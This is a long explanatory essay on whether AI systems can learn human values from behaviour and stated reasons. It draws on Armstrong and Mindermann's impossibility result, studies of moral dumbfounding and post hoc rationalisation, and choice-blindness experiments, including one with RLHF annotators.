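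People sometimes express regret for show. A system could be trained to discount misleading statements using examples that people have labelled as honest or misleading, but the labels are also statements that people make. If Dana can mislead a listener about her values, she can also mislead him about whether she is telling the truth. If her colleagues do the labelling, their biases affect the labels too. The number *f* in the earlier calculation is likewise a normative assumption.

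Even calling something a bias requires a normative assumption. Armstrong imagines three versions of an experiment in which people offer different amounts for the same product. In the first, they have just heard an irrelevant random number. In the second, the seller has complimented or insulted them. In the third, the seller has done the same, and the organisers will broadcast the exchange to the world. The offers could change by the same amount each time, but Armstrong would call the change a bias after the random number, perfectly rational after the public insult, and somewhere in between after the private one. These judgements depend on our beliefs that random numbers don't matter and that public humiliation does, which don't come from the offers.

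So we can't tell from Dana's behaviour alone whether her harshness towards Tom is a lapse. Many people think they owe their friends more leniency than they owe others. If Dana does too, the difference between her verdicts may be partly due to loyalty, and a learner that corrects the whole difference will remove something she values.

### Preferences inside mental models

Armstrong's own theory of human values starts from a normative assumption, and he acknowledges that he chose it. People compare mental models of situations, as when somebody wishes she were rich instead of poor, or avoids an alley because she might get mugged. Armstrong proposes to count these comparisons as preferences. The comparisons happen inside the head, so two people with the same policy could make different ones. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a learner that can identify these comparisons.

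Under this proposal, an AI system would ask short hypothetical questions that don't put people in an unusual state of mind, because a long or leading conversation can create a new preference. It would give more weight to strongly held preferences. It would then adjust the weights using people's preferences about their own preferences, such as a wish to be less spiteful, and add up the results to give each outcome one score.

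Dana's stated reason is evidence here about a comparison she makes in her head. Her grudge is in her head too, and how much it counts depends partly on whether she would like to be rid of it. Both are hard to find in a brain. Researchers have to establish which pattern of activity represents Tom or honesty. They also have to establish that the comparison existed before they asked about it, because even a short "why?" might prompt Dana to invent one.

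Armstrong also proposed running a lie detector on what people say about their values, and *Using lying to detect human values* explains why it might work. People have a model of their own values that feels to them like knowledge of a fact, so misreporting it should cause the same grimaces and hesitation as any other lie. This is plausible but hard to test, because researchers would already need to know what some people value to tell when they were lying about it. A commenter adds that "I value animals" is almost worthless as evidence, whereas "I value animals more than economic growth" would be more informative. A lie detector would presumably also be more useful on the second statement.

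### People already agree about each other

Many people instinctively reject the theorem, and even Armstrong found it counterintuitive at first. People seem to do every day what the theorem rules out. For example, Tom could watch Dana for a month and form a decent idea of what she wants. Another colleague would probably form much the same idea, Dana might well confirm it, and both colleagues could use it to predict what she does next.

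In *Is my result wrong?*, Armstrong answers that people share the assumptions that the theorem says they need. Evolution has given everyone similar machinery for empathy, which takes in behaviour and puts out preferences. Write *E* for this machinery, *h* for what Dana has done, and *ȟ* for her inside view of her own deliberations. Then

$$E_{\text{Tom}}(h) \approx E_{\text{colleague}}(h) \approx E_{\text{Dana}}(\check{h})$$

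The agreement is genuine, but these aren't independent measurements. Thermometers from the same faulty batch also agree with each other.

This reply does not refute the theorem, but it limits how much the theorem matters in practice. A learner that copied human empathy would probably do well on ordinary lies at work. Armstrong accepts that trusting your gut is a good way to judge other people, but worries about AI systems that could change the world in ways our empathy never had to deal with. The way people interpret behaviour also varies between cultures. In a study Armstrong cites, Americans tended to explain behaviour by a person's character, while Indians gave more weight to circumstances. One observer might attribute Dana's harshness to spite and another to a bad month at the office.

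Programmers already build their own empathy into AI systems, often without noticing. Armstrong's example is a clickbait detector. To label an article as clickbait, the programmers have to judge that people will click on it and that it isn't what those people really want to read. Click records don't contain the second fact. The programmers are therefore supplying normative assumptions, though they may think of this as debugging. The detector is likely to do badly on articles unlike the ones they judged.

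Another objection, from a user called Veedrac, was that simplicity might separate a physical person who competently pursues good outcomes from one who is systematically terrible at pursuing bad ones, even if it can't separate two pairs of symbols that differ by a minus sign. Armstrong (2019), in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, replied that a person's preferences are an interpretation we choose for some purpose, not a fact about the person. Similarly, the philosopher Daniel Dennett recommends treating an object as a rational agent when that helps to predict it. On Armstrong's view, an AI system that predicted people perfectly could conclude that they are fully rational without being wrong.

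That goes further than the theorem does. A commenter on *Is my result wrong?* pointed out that a similar argument would show that computers have no files. A physicist could in principle predict everything a computer does without mentioning files, and the link between files and particles is hard to spell out, but the computer still has files. The commenter suggests assuming, roughly, that what people do serves their values better than most of the other things they could have done. This rules out the anti-rational, indifferent and reversed pairs, but not the fully rational one. It is still an assumption, though very few people would dispute it.

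### Evidence from inside the mind

Knowledge of how the brain works is a more direct reply to the theorem, which is about a learner that has only the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker game. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat it only if he holds the two remaining tens. Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she is probably ahead. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. Her call is consistent with both goals, even though they are exact opposites.

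If we could read Alice's algorithm, we could see whether it used the cards or Bob's manner to estimate her chance of winning, and how it used that estimate. But we would have to be sure that the part labelled "chance of winning" stands for that. Knowing the algorithm isn't always enough either, since we know the whole algorithm of the agent with three buttons and still can't say what it wants.

Studying a person's brain may be more helpful than observing her behaviour. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes a theory from the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes, who divides the brain into a part that learns from experience and a mostly hardwired part that sets the goals and reward signals for that learning. If this is right, a learner could study the reward signals instead of guessing at a reward function. It would still need an assumption about how those signals relate to values,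 because somebody can get a rush from a drug and wish she didn't.

The alignment researchers Wentworth and Lorell argue in *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* that people treat their own reward signals as evidence about what they value, and form beliefs about their values in roughly the way they form beliefs about anything else. Those beliefs can be wrong. Someone may think she values power, then get a chance to gain it by stepping on other people and feel far more squeamish than she expected. If she would have felt that way all along, she has learned something about her values rather than changed them.

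Wentworth and Lorell compare values to an invented object that exists only on a television screen. Viewers can still discover a scratch on the object and predict that the scratch will be there later. Values are real in this sense if describing them is a good way to compress a person's reward signals. When half the screen goes blue, viewers conclude that the television is broken, and on this view a drug rush is a similar fault in the reward signal. When the screen consistently shows one object early on and a different one later, the object has changed, and Wentworth and Lorell think ageing and having children can change values in the same way.

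If they are right, Dana's stated reason expresses a belief about her values, which can be mistaken even if she is sincere. She can also correct that belief if, for example, she notices that she feels only relief when a friend's lie gets a colleague out of trouble, and decides that she cares less about honesty than she thought.

One commenter objected that some drug users say they love the drug and don't think it hijacked anything. The reward signals don't settle whether these users or Wentworth and Lorell have described the rush correctly. Another pointed out that a child whose friends prize hard work may learn to get good feelings from dutiful effort, when different parents would have led her to get them from solving puzzles. Wentworth and Lorell concede that their view rests on an empirical bet, because a person's reward signals might not compress into any consistent set of values.

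Their account avoids the theorem by using evidence that a policy doesn't contain. But it again relies on simplicity, now applied to reward signals, and on the normative assumption that reward signals are the right evidence for values.

### Starting with assumptions

A practical learner doesn't have to start by treating every planner as equally likely. Armstrong and Mindermann agree, and say their result is no reason for despair. They hope that a few minimal assumptions about planners and rewards will let a learner infer the rest from enough data.

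A commenter on the post about H suggested one such assumption, that people get better with practice at getting what they want. Suppose a toddler has to choose between a cupcake and a cricket. The first time, she eats the cricket and cries, which doesn't show what she prefers. By the fiftieth time, she reliably takes the cupcake and smiles. If the learner assumes that she is improving, it can infer that she prefers cupcakes without assuming that she was ever fully rational. It can also start to treat smiles as evidence about other choices.

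Stronger assumptions allow more exact learning. *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?* (2024) assumed an economic model in which people are averse to disappointment, gave a language model choices that fitted it, and tested the language model's recommendations on new problems. The language model learned the preferences reliably in some regions of the economic model and persistently failed in others. These failures could be identified because the assumed preferences determined the right answers, but nobody has a set of right answers for Dana.

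A learner with a bad assumption may never detect it. Armstrong and Mindermann note that if a learner treats people's errors as random noise, repeated mistakes of the same kind bias its inferences. If a learner made this assumption about Dana and she condemned Tom a hundred times, it would treat each verdict as more evidence that she was applying a principle and never consider that she might resent him.

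## Explanations composed after the judgement

Dana's resentment would do less damage if she could report it, because a learner who heard "I can't stand him" would discount her verdict on Tom. But many psychologists think people rarely know what drives their moral verdicts. On their view, people judge first and look for reasons afterwards, so even a sincere reason may have a low *f*, the probability that it names what actually moved the person.

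### Four identical pairs of stockings

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe a consumer survey in which they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. People tended to choose the rightmost pair, picking it almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and virtually everyone denied that it had mattered when the interviewer asked about it directly.

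Nisbett and Wilson found the effect of position by accident, after failing to influence shoppers with the smell of the garments. They weren't sure why position mattered, though shoppers may habitually hold off on choosing the first things they see.

Their explanation is that people answer by working out what would plausibly lead somebody to make such a choice, rather than by remembering how they decided. Better fabric is a plausible reason to prefer a pair of stockings, unlike the pair's position on the table.

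Another of their experiments supports this more directly. They gave 152 students a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some copies left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to how moving students found the passage, yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Students whose copies lacked the description then read it separately and predicted almost the same effect. The students who had read it in the passage seem to have known no more about its effect on them than the students who were guessing.

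If Dana explains herself in this way, a colleague who knows how people generally feel about lying could have given the same explanation. Her reason is then the stock answer from the earlier calculation, and the learner can learn from it what people think is wrong with lies, but not much about Dana.

People can also reverse cause and effect. Nisbett and Wilson showed students one of two interviews with a college teacher who had a European accent. He was warm in one and cold and distrustful in the other. Most of the students who saw the cold version found his looks, mannerisms and accent irritating, although these were essentially the same in both. They denied that disliking him had affected these ratings, and insisted that these traits had made them dislike him. Dana may similarly believe that she dislikes Tom because he lies, when she actually judges his lie harshly because she dislikes him.

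Stated reasons can still be right. Nisbett and Wilson expect people to be right when the real influence is easy to notice and is a plausible cause, and such a reason is faithful even if the person guessed it. They also admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they predicted the influences no better than the participants reported them. Researchers who later studied self-report dispute how far Nisbett and Wilson's conclusion extends.

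*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) offers another reading of the stocking study, arguing that sceptics have misidentified what introspection is supposed to reveal there. A shopper might know that she chose the pair that seemed best made without knowing why it seemed so. Likewise, Dana might be right that Tom's lie struck her as a breach of trust, but not know that resentment made it strike her so hard. A learner could still use this kind of reason, because it would correctly identify something she cares about, even though it leaves out the resentment that exaggerated her reaction.

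### The lawyer and the judge

In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, Haidt (2001) applied this kind of argument to morality. He defines a moral intuition as a moral judgement that appears suddenly in consciousness, with a feeling of good or bad but no awareness of having weighed evidence. Moral reasoning is conscious and takes effort. His social intuitionist model has six links between them, which we can follow through Dana's case.

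Dana hears what Tom did and immediately feels that it was wrong, which is the intuitive judgement link. When someone asks her why, she searches for arguments that support the verdict she already has, which is the post hoc reasoning link. She then tells a colleague that people have to be able to rely on each other's word. Haidt calls this reasoned persuasion, but thinks it rarely works, and when it does, it's by triggering a new intuition in the colleague rather than by logic. The colleague might also come to condemn Tom without any argument, simply because Dana does and he likes her, which is the social persuasion link.

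Haidt thinks moral judgement consists mainly of these four processes, and that the other two are less common. In the reasoned judgement link, Dana reasons her way to a verdict that overrides her intuition. This should happen mostly when the intuition is weak and she has attention to spare. If the intuition is strong, it may persist despite the verdict she states. In the private reflection link, she imagines being in Tom's position, with a report due and an impatient manager, and feels a second intuition that competes with the first.

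According to Haidt, a person who has to justify a moral verdict behaves like a lawyer building a case, not a judge looking for the truth. If so, a learner should trust Dana's reasons more when she was torn at first, or when thinking it over changed her mind, because those are the cases where her reasoning could have affected the verdict.

It is hard to tell from interviews whether a judgement or its explanation came first. For example, people who oppose abortion generally believe that life begins at conception, but Haidt points out that their opposition could equally have led to the belief. In an earlier study, Haidt and two colleagues asked Americans and Brazilians about acts that were offensive but harmless, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag. Most participants said nobody was hurt, but they still usually condemned the acts. Their expected discomfort at watching the acts predicted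 their verdicts better than their answers about harm did.

Haidt presents the model as a plausible alternative rather than an established fact, because much of the evidence comes from outside morality. *Moral judgment as information processing* adds that most demonstrations of people reasoning towards a favoured conclusion concern judgements about themselves, whereas people often make moral judgements about matters where they have no stake. But it finds that moral verdicts can bias later reasoning even in those cases. Dana does have a stake in Tom's case, because he got the promotion she wanted.

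Haidt also warns that making people search for reasons for an attitude can temporarily change it. A system that asks "why?" after every verdict may therefore get different verdicts than one that doesn't.

### People who run out of reasons

Moral dumbfounding is sticking to a moral judgement while admitting that one can't give a reason for it. In *Moral dumbfounding*, Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000) tried to produce it by interviewing about 30 University of Virginia students about a set of stories. In the best-known story, an adult brother and sister, Julie and Mark, decide to have sex once while travelling together. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. In another, a woman who works in a pathology lab cooks and eats a piece of a donated corpse.

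For comparison, the students considered whether a man called Heinz should steal a drug to save his dying wife. The researchers also asked them to drink juice in which a sterilised cockroach had been dipped, and to sign a paper selling their soul for two dollars. According to *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, the researchers expected students to weigh the considerations calmly in Heinz's case, but to react strongly to the other tasks without being able to say why.

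The interviewer argued against each answer. If a student said that Julie and Mark risked having a disabled child, the interviewer mentioned the contraception. If a student said that the couple would be hurt, the interviewer replied that the story rules this out. At the start, 20% of the students said that what Julie and Mark did was OK, and by the end only 32% did.

*Moral Dumbfounding*, a set of lecture slides that quotes the original manuscript, reports that students made significantly more unsupported declarations, such as "It's just wrong to do that!", about the siblings than about Heinz, and more often said they couldn't explain themselves. In a follow-up experiment, a distracting task made dumbfounding more common but didn't change the verdicts, as we should expect if people need attention to find reasons but not to reach a verdict.

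Haidt told Sommers (2005) in an interview that some of the students were flustered, while others were "comfortably dumbfounded" and calmly said it was just wrong. Haidt concluded that knowing something is wrong and explaining why are completely separate processes.

### Did the students have reasons after all?

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that the students didn't believe the story. They asked 24 undergraduates to rate how believable parts of it were, from 0 to 100. The undergraduates found it believable that Julie and Mark would keep the secret (83 on average), but not that their relationship would be unharmed (25) or that there would be no bad consequences for them or anyone close to them (20).

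Royzman and colleagues then interviewed another 28 students, of whom 21 condemned the siblings. The students picked reasons from a list and could add their own. The interviewer went through the precautions in the story and told them it was "a given" that no harm had occurred or would occur. None of the students who heard this changed their verdict, but the average number of reasons they gave fell from 2.04 to 0.28. Fifteen of the 21 chose a statement that they had no strong reason but just felt the act was wrong, which so far looks like dumbfounding.

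But when the interviewer asked what they actually believed, all 21 said they couldn't believe there would be no bad consequences. Seventeen had given answers that conflicted in this way, and when the interviewer pointed this out, all agreed that they shouldn't have dropped their reasons. Some couldn't explain why they had. Most of the others said they had felt under pressure, or had assumed they were supposed to answer as if no harm could happen.

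The students had also dropped reasons that the interviewer's argument didn't address. Someone who condemns drunk driving because it *could* kill people needn't withdraw that reason when the driver gets home safely. Yet of the 17 students who gave this kind of reason or appealed to a moral rule, 15 withdrew at least one such reason.

This should worry anyone who hopes to find people's real reasons by cross-examining them. Suppose a system replies to Dana that the manager never read Tom's report, so no trust was lost. She may fall silent because she thinks a different kind of answer is expected, and the system may then wrongly conclude that trust had nothing to do with her verdict.

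In a third study, Royzman and colleagues tried to count the people who had no reason for their verdict. They asked 53 students for a verdict on the siblings. Four weeks later, they asked the students whether they believed the act was harmless, and whether breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if it harms someone. Fourteen students answered yes to both, and four of these had condemned the siblings. The researchers interviewed those four and pointed out the inconsistency. One changed her verdict, one changed her principle, and one said he had only meant that society disapproves. The fourth kept his verdict without resolving the inconsistency, so the researchers counted one of the 53 students as dumbfounded.

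*A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding* (Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2019) developed the point about risk. The researchers changed Julie and Mark into cousins and asked 238 people how likely it was that harm could have resulted. The more likely people thought it was, the more severely they judged the act (a correlation of 0.64). In a later experiment with 636 people, some read about three ways things could have gone wrong, such as the family finding out, while others read about three irrelevant changes, such as a holiday in Switzerland. Reading about possible harm raised the average wrongness rating on a seven-point scale from 4.57 to 5.04 for the cousins' act and from 6.11 to 6.46 for eating the corpse.

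So a reason can shift a verdict, even on a taboo subject, but these effects were small and the verdicts were already harsh. In another of their experiments, verdicts on the cousins correlated more closely with disgust (0.80) than with perceived risk (0.61), though correlations can't show which of the two influenced the verdicts.

### Having a reason and being moved by it

McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017), in *Searching for moral dumbfounding*, repeated the interviews and then developed a computer version. It presents arguments against the person's verdict, then offers a choice between "There is nothing wrong", "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason" and "It's wrong and I can provide a valid reason". In two of their studies, 20% and 16% of participants were dumbfounded. If answers such as "it's just wrong" also count, the figures rise to 32% and 24%.

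The results on the siblings and similar stories depend heavily on what researchers count as dumbfounding:

| Study | What counts as dumbfounding | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Björklund and colleagues | Not accepting the siblings' act by the end of the interview | 68% |
| Royzman and colleagues, second study | Condemning the act and choosing the statement about having no strong reason | 54% |
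| Royzman and colleagues, third study | Condemning the act while accepting both that it was harmless and that only harm would make it wrong, and not backing down | 2% |
| McHugh and colleagues, two studies | Admitting to having no reason | 20% and 16% |
| The same two studies | Admitting to having no reason, or only declaring the act wrong | 32% and 24% |

The 68% is too high, because it includes anyone who kept a verdict and had a good reason for it. The 2% may be too low. McHugh, McGann and colleagues, in *Reasons or Rationalisations* (2020), object that picking a reason from a questionnaire doesn't show that the reason guided the verdict. They also point out that the interviews in the third study put students under pressure to look consistent. Before those interviews, four of the 53 students met the criteria, which is significantly more than zero.

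Royzman and colleagues concede that people tend to infer harm from wrongness, so some students may have condemned Julie and Mark first and then concluded that they would suffer. This case matters most for a value learner, because such a student sincerely believes in the harm and can cite it as a reason, even though it didn't produce her verdict.

McHugh and colleagues therefore set a stricter test. In one study, they counted participants as having a reason only if they wrote it down unprompted and later endorsed it. In another, participants also had to apply their objection to harm consistently in other situations. Few did all of this, and some were still dumbfounded under the new criteria. But the test may be too strict. Dana could condemn Tom because of harm and forget about harm the next day, and her reason for condemning him would still be faithful.

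McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Just wrong?*, used the computer version with students in China, a sample from India, and a sample drawn mainly from the Middle East and North Africa. The Chinese students were most often dumbfounded by the story about eating human flesh. The other two samples were most often dumbfounded by the story about pushing a man off a bridge to stop a trolley that would otherwise kill five people. In Western samples, the story about the siblings tends to dumbfound people most often.

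Their explanation is that people learn to treat some acts as wrong by repeatedly reacting to them that way, often without discussing why. Taboos are a good example, because people avoid talking about them. If this is right, Dana will probably never be dumbfounded about lying, because she has heard people explain what is wrong with it since childhood. But a ready explanation can still be unfaithful, as the shoppers' were. A learner can at least respond sensibly to "I don't know" by giving the reason no weight, but it gets no such warning from a fluent answer.

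It may also help to ask about the person rather than the act. Uhlmann and Zhu found that people were less likely to be dumbfounded when justifying a judgement about someone who did a harmless but offensive thing than when justifying a judgement about the act itself. Dana might find it easier to say what Tom's lie reveals about him. But given her grudge, a learner should probably trust her least on that question.

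### Some principles are easier to state than others

Cushman, Young and Greene (2010), in *Our multi-system moral psychology*, list people's inability to justify strong moral convictions among the main motivations for the view that verdicts are intuitive. But that inability could be partial. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, tested it separately for three principles:

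- Harm that someone causes by acting is worse than harm that someone allows by failing to act.
- Harm that someone intends as a means to a goal is worse than harm that they only foresee as a side effect.
- Harm that involves physical contact with the victim is worse than harm that doesn't.

They gave people pairs of dilemmas that differed in only one of these respects. People's verdicts followed all three principles. The researchers then asked those who had judged the two cases differently to explain why. People could generally state the principles about action and contact, but generally couldn't state the one about means and side effects, even though it had affected their verdicts. Some people who mentioned contact were reluctant to accept that it ought to matter.

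This is more useful to a value learner than a single estimate of how often people are right about themselves, because it suggests using a different *f* for each kind of reason. Suppose Dana judges Tom more harshly for saying that the report was finished than for letting the manager go on assuming it. If she explains that he actually said something false, the learner has some grounds to believe her. If she doesn't mention whether Tom meant to deceive the manager or merely foresaw that he would, the learner shouldn't conclude that the difference is irrelevant to her. A learner using the method that Peng and colleagues tested on mushrooms would draw roughly that conclusion, and could delete from its model of Dana's values a principle that she follows but can't put into words.

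People's reluctance to endorse the contact principle raises a different problem. A learner meant to predict verdicts should keep the principle because people follow it, but one meant to learn the values people endorse might drop it, and would need their explanations to detect that it should.

This experiment is limited in two ways. It concerned physical harm rather than lies, and someone who sees two nearly identical cases side by side could spot the difference between them without having used it in her verdict, so being able to state a principle is weaker evidence than it seems that the principle guided the judgement. The failure to state the principle about means and side effects is harder to dismiss, because the pairs should have made that difference easier to notice too.

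### What the explanations are for

Reasons often come too late to affect the verdict, but Cushman (2019), in *Rationalization is rational*, argues that inventing them still helps the person who does it. Habit, instinct and social norms all influence what people do without calculating which action would best serve their goals. After acting, a person invents the beliefs and desires that would have made the action rational, and often adopts them as her own. This is a fiction, because she didn't act on them. But habits and norms can contain useful information, and the fiction puts that information into a form she can reason with later.

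Food taboos in Fiji protect people against dangerous toxins in some sea creatures. Suppose a woman avoids a certain fish only because everyone around her does. When a child asks why, she says that the fish is bad for you. She is right about the fish, though that isn't the reason she avoids it. Once she believes this explanation, she can use it to decide whether to eat another fish that the taboo doesn't cover.

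Cushman connects this process to inverse reinforcement learning. In effect, Dana watches herself condemn Tom and infers what she must value. She faces a version of the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann described, since her verdict could come from either a principle about trust or a grudge. She can also consult her feelings, but the experiment with the cold teacher suggests that people can misread those too.

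If Cushman is right, a post hoc reason can be a good guide to a person's later verdicts even if it poorly explains the verdict that prompted it. A learner should then test Dana's reason on verdicts she gives after she has had time to adopt it. It could also give some weight to a reason known to be unfaithful, because the underlying intuition may reflect experience that Dana can't put into words. But if her grudge produced the verdict, it may reflect little wisdom. Asking her to explain it may also leave her with a stricter rule about lying than she had before, in which case the learner would have helped create the value it records.

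Mercier and Sperber (2011), in *Why do humans reason?*, argue that reasoning is for persuading other people and for judging their arguments. This would explain why people look mainly for arguments on their own side, since a speaker who wants to convince someone has little use for opposing arguments. Listeners have to be more careful, because they could be persuaded of something false. People should therefore be better at judging reasons than at producing them. Mercier and Sperber cite a logic puzzle in which people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. Few people solve it alone, but groups that discuss it do much better, because people recognise the right argument when somebody else explains it.

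Dana's reason then shows what she expects her listeners to accept. A learner could use it to find out which justifications her colleagues recognise, but she might give Tom's friends a different reason than she gives her own. Mercier and Sperber's theory suggests collecting reasons from many people and asking others to judge them, instead of treating each reason as a report on the person who gave it. Irving and Askell's proposal for debate relies on a similar hope.

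Haidt's model makes this look less promising. If an argument persuades people by triggering a new feeling, their acceptance shows that it moved them, but the argument may still be bad. The card puzzle can't settle the matter for morality, because people can check its answer once they have seen the explanation. Nobody can check Dana's claim about trust that way, and colleagues who also resent Tom may find it convincing for the wrong reason. Agreement from people who began on Tom's side would give a learner better evidence, because they have a motive to look for holes in her argument.

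## People who defend a view they did not state

Researchers can secretly change a person's recorded verdict to test whether the person's reasons depend on it. Suppose Dana marks on a form that Tom's lie was wrong, somebody alters the form to show that she excused it, and she then explains fluently why the lie was fine. Her explanation can't describe how she reached that verdict, because she had reached the opposite one.

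People show choice blindness when they fail to notice that somebody has swapped their recorded choice, and they often go on to justify the choice they didn't make. Petter Johansson and colleagues introduced a method for testing this in 2005. They asked people which of two photographed faces was more attractive, used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph, and asked why they had chosen it. People reported only 13% of the swaps at the time, and often gave reasons for preferring the face they had rejected. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, repeated the experiment on a computer with 32 people in Singapore, who reported 17% of the swaps at the time.

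We might expect people to keep better track of their moral opinions than of which stranger's face they prefer, because they are bad at remembering strangers' faces and the preference matters little.

### A survey with a hidden slip of paper

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, recruited 160 people walking through a park. Each rated 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated statements of general principle, such as whether an action can be permissible even if it might harm the innocent. The others rated statements about issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the government should monitor email to fight crime and terrorism.

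The survey was on a clipboard, and some of the statements on its first page were printed on a lightly glued slip of paper. When participants folded that page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue and came off. This exposed the same statements with their meanings reversed but left the ratings unchanged. Someone who had strongly agreed that email surveillance should be forbidden now appeared to have strongly agreed that it should be permitted.

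The experimenter asked participants to turn back to the first page, read three of the statements aloud and explain their ratings. Two of the three statements had been reversed. Before each explanation, the experimenter summed up the rating in a question ("so you do agree that...?") to make sure that participants understood what it implied.

Participants corrected about 47% of the reversals, mostly on the spot, but 69% of participants accepted at least one. That 69% includes people who caught one reversal and missed the other. Hardly anyone suspected a trick. People who noticed a reversal usually said they must have misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale.

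The more strongly people had agreed or disagreed with a statement, the more likely they were to correct its reversal. This may be partly because the trick changed strong ratings more, turning a 9 into a 1 but a 6 only into a 4. Even so, people missed 31% of the reversals when their original rating was at either end of the scale. Those who said they held strong moral opinions in general did no better than the rest.

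Hall and colleagues then examined the arguments for the reversed statements. They transcribed the recordings, removed any mention of the rating's direction, and asked three raters to judge from the argument alone where the speaker stood on the nine-point scale. The raters' estimates correlated strongly with the reversed ratings (0.71), at least as strongly as with the real ratings of unaltered statements (0.59). The stronger the opinion people appeared to hold, the more strongly they argued for it. Of the participants, 53% argued at least once for the opposite of their original opinion so clearly that all three raters agreed on it.

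Hall and colleagues are reluctant to say that an opinion isn't real if its owner will defend the opposite a few minutes later, because then about half of Swedes would have had no real opinion on the most prominent moral issues of the day. They think their results support Haidt's view that people mostly construct reasons after the verdict, but the results also raise a problem for that view. If a gut feeling had produced the original verdict, the reversed statement should have felt wrong when the person read it aloud. Dana, for example, would probably notice a form on which she had excused Tom, because she resents him.

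Hall and colleagues also suggest that people may be flexible because the issues are complicated. Someone who opposes email surveillance may still see that it could prevent an attack. If she mentions this when defending the reversed statement, her reason doesn't explain her original verdict, but it may be something she cares about and gave less weight the first time.

### Swapped answers in RLHF annotation

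Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the method on the kind of judgment that developers collect for RLHF. Fifty online workers each picked the better answer in 20 pairs of short chatbot answers from a public Anthropic dataset. They had to write a justification for ten of their choices. For four of those ten, the page showed the answer they had rejected under the heading "You selected this response as the better one".

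Participants noticed 18 of the 200 swaps and missed 91%. Of the 50 participants, 39 missed all four of theirs. Wu sorted the justifications by what they referred to:

| What the participant wrote | Number of swapped trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| That this wasn't the answer they had picked | 18 | 9% |
| Something that matched the answer they had originally picked | 69 | 34.5% |
| Something that matched the swapped answer | 42 | 21% |
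| Something too generic to match either | 71 | 35.5% |

One participant compared two explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star and picked the one about Venus shining brightly in the morning sky. The page then showed the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet and as the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The participant praised this answer as specific and accurate, and cited its remark about brightness. That remark can't have been why they chose the first answer, which didn't include it.

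People missed 91% of the swaps but clearly invented a reason for the swapped answer in only 21% of them. More often, they gave a reason that fitted their real choice while looking at the wrong text. One participant praised an answer for its details about what Columbus wanted to do, which were in the answer they had picked, not the one on the page. Of the 111 justifications given after a missed swap that were specific enough to match one answer, 62% matched the answer the participant had originally chosen. This makes stated reasons look more reliable than the 91% suggests. But a reason can match the chosen answer without being the reason for the choice, since a participant might have picked the answer for its length and mentioned Columbus afterwards.

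Language models first sorted the justifications, and Wu checked the sorting by hand. A second round of model raters moved 13 justifications out of the group that matched the swapped answer, so the boundaries between the groups are a bit uncertain.

The sample was also small. Wu estimates that people miss 86% to 94% of swaps, but this range is based on treating the 200 trials as independent. Each person contributed four trials, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

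The set-up matters more, because participants were judging unfamiliar texts, had no stake in which one won, and could check the answer on the justification page only against their memory. That page showed a single answer without its earlier A or B label. Professional annotation sites often keep both answers on screen, as Wu acknowledges, so people would presumably catch more swaps there.

People also seem to catch more swaps when the choice matters to them. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe et al., 2025) describes research in which children choosing between familiar chocolate brands caught about 85% of the swaps, and people who had answered questions about their own misconduct, such as cheating in an exam, caught almost all of them. Dana's verdict on a colleague she resents is probably more like these choices than like a choice between two answers about Lucifer.

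### Noticing without saying so

Some of the people who seem blind to a swap have noticed it and kept quiet. Nine of Wu's participants never objected to a swap but described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. In the Singapore experiment, 37.5% of participants reported a swap at the time, and the figure rose to 75% after Taya and colleagues asked whether there were any problems with the task. When the researchers said that some people had seen swapped faces and asked participants whether they had too, 81% said yes, though some may have been guessing.

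Grassi and colleagues designed two experiments to find these silent detections. In the first, 41 people picked the more beautiful of two colour photographs, and on eight of the 30 trials the computer showed them the one they had rejected. Participants reported 56% of the swaps at the time. The researchers then revealed the trick and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet. They picked out 83% of the swaps they hadn't reported.

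Some participants said they thought they had pressed the wrong key. Ten people never reported a swap, and nine of them had assumed the swaps were part of the experiment. Eight of the ten said they had given reasons for choosing the photograph on the screen even though they knew they hadn't chosen it.

The second experiment used black-and-white faces, and its 23 participants later picked out only 29% of the swaps they hadn't reported. More than a third of their picks were wrong, so some of the correct ones were probably lucky guesses. Grassi and colleagues estimate that, across both experiments, participants had noticed about two-thirds of the swaps they didn't report.

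Grassi and colleagues also measured participants' pupils, which widen when people are surprised. Pupils widened more on swapped trials than on ordinary ones, whether or not the person said anything about the swap. They take this as further evidence that people noticed. But in the second experiment, pupils also widened on swaps that people neither reported nor recognised later, so the widening may sometimes reflect surprise that never became conscious.

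Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, found similar signs of doubt about political opinions. Before Argentina's 2015 presidential election, 2,472 people completed an online survey that moved two of their answers to the other side of the scale. They then rated their confidence in each answer and could change it. They left 55% of the altered answers unchanged. Yet of the 816 people who changed neither altered answer, 60% were less confident in both of those than in both of the unaltered answers they reviewed, compared with about 17% expected by chance.

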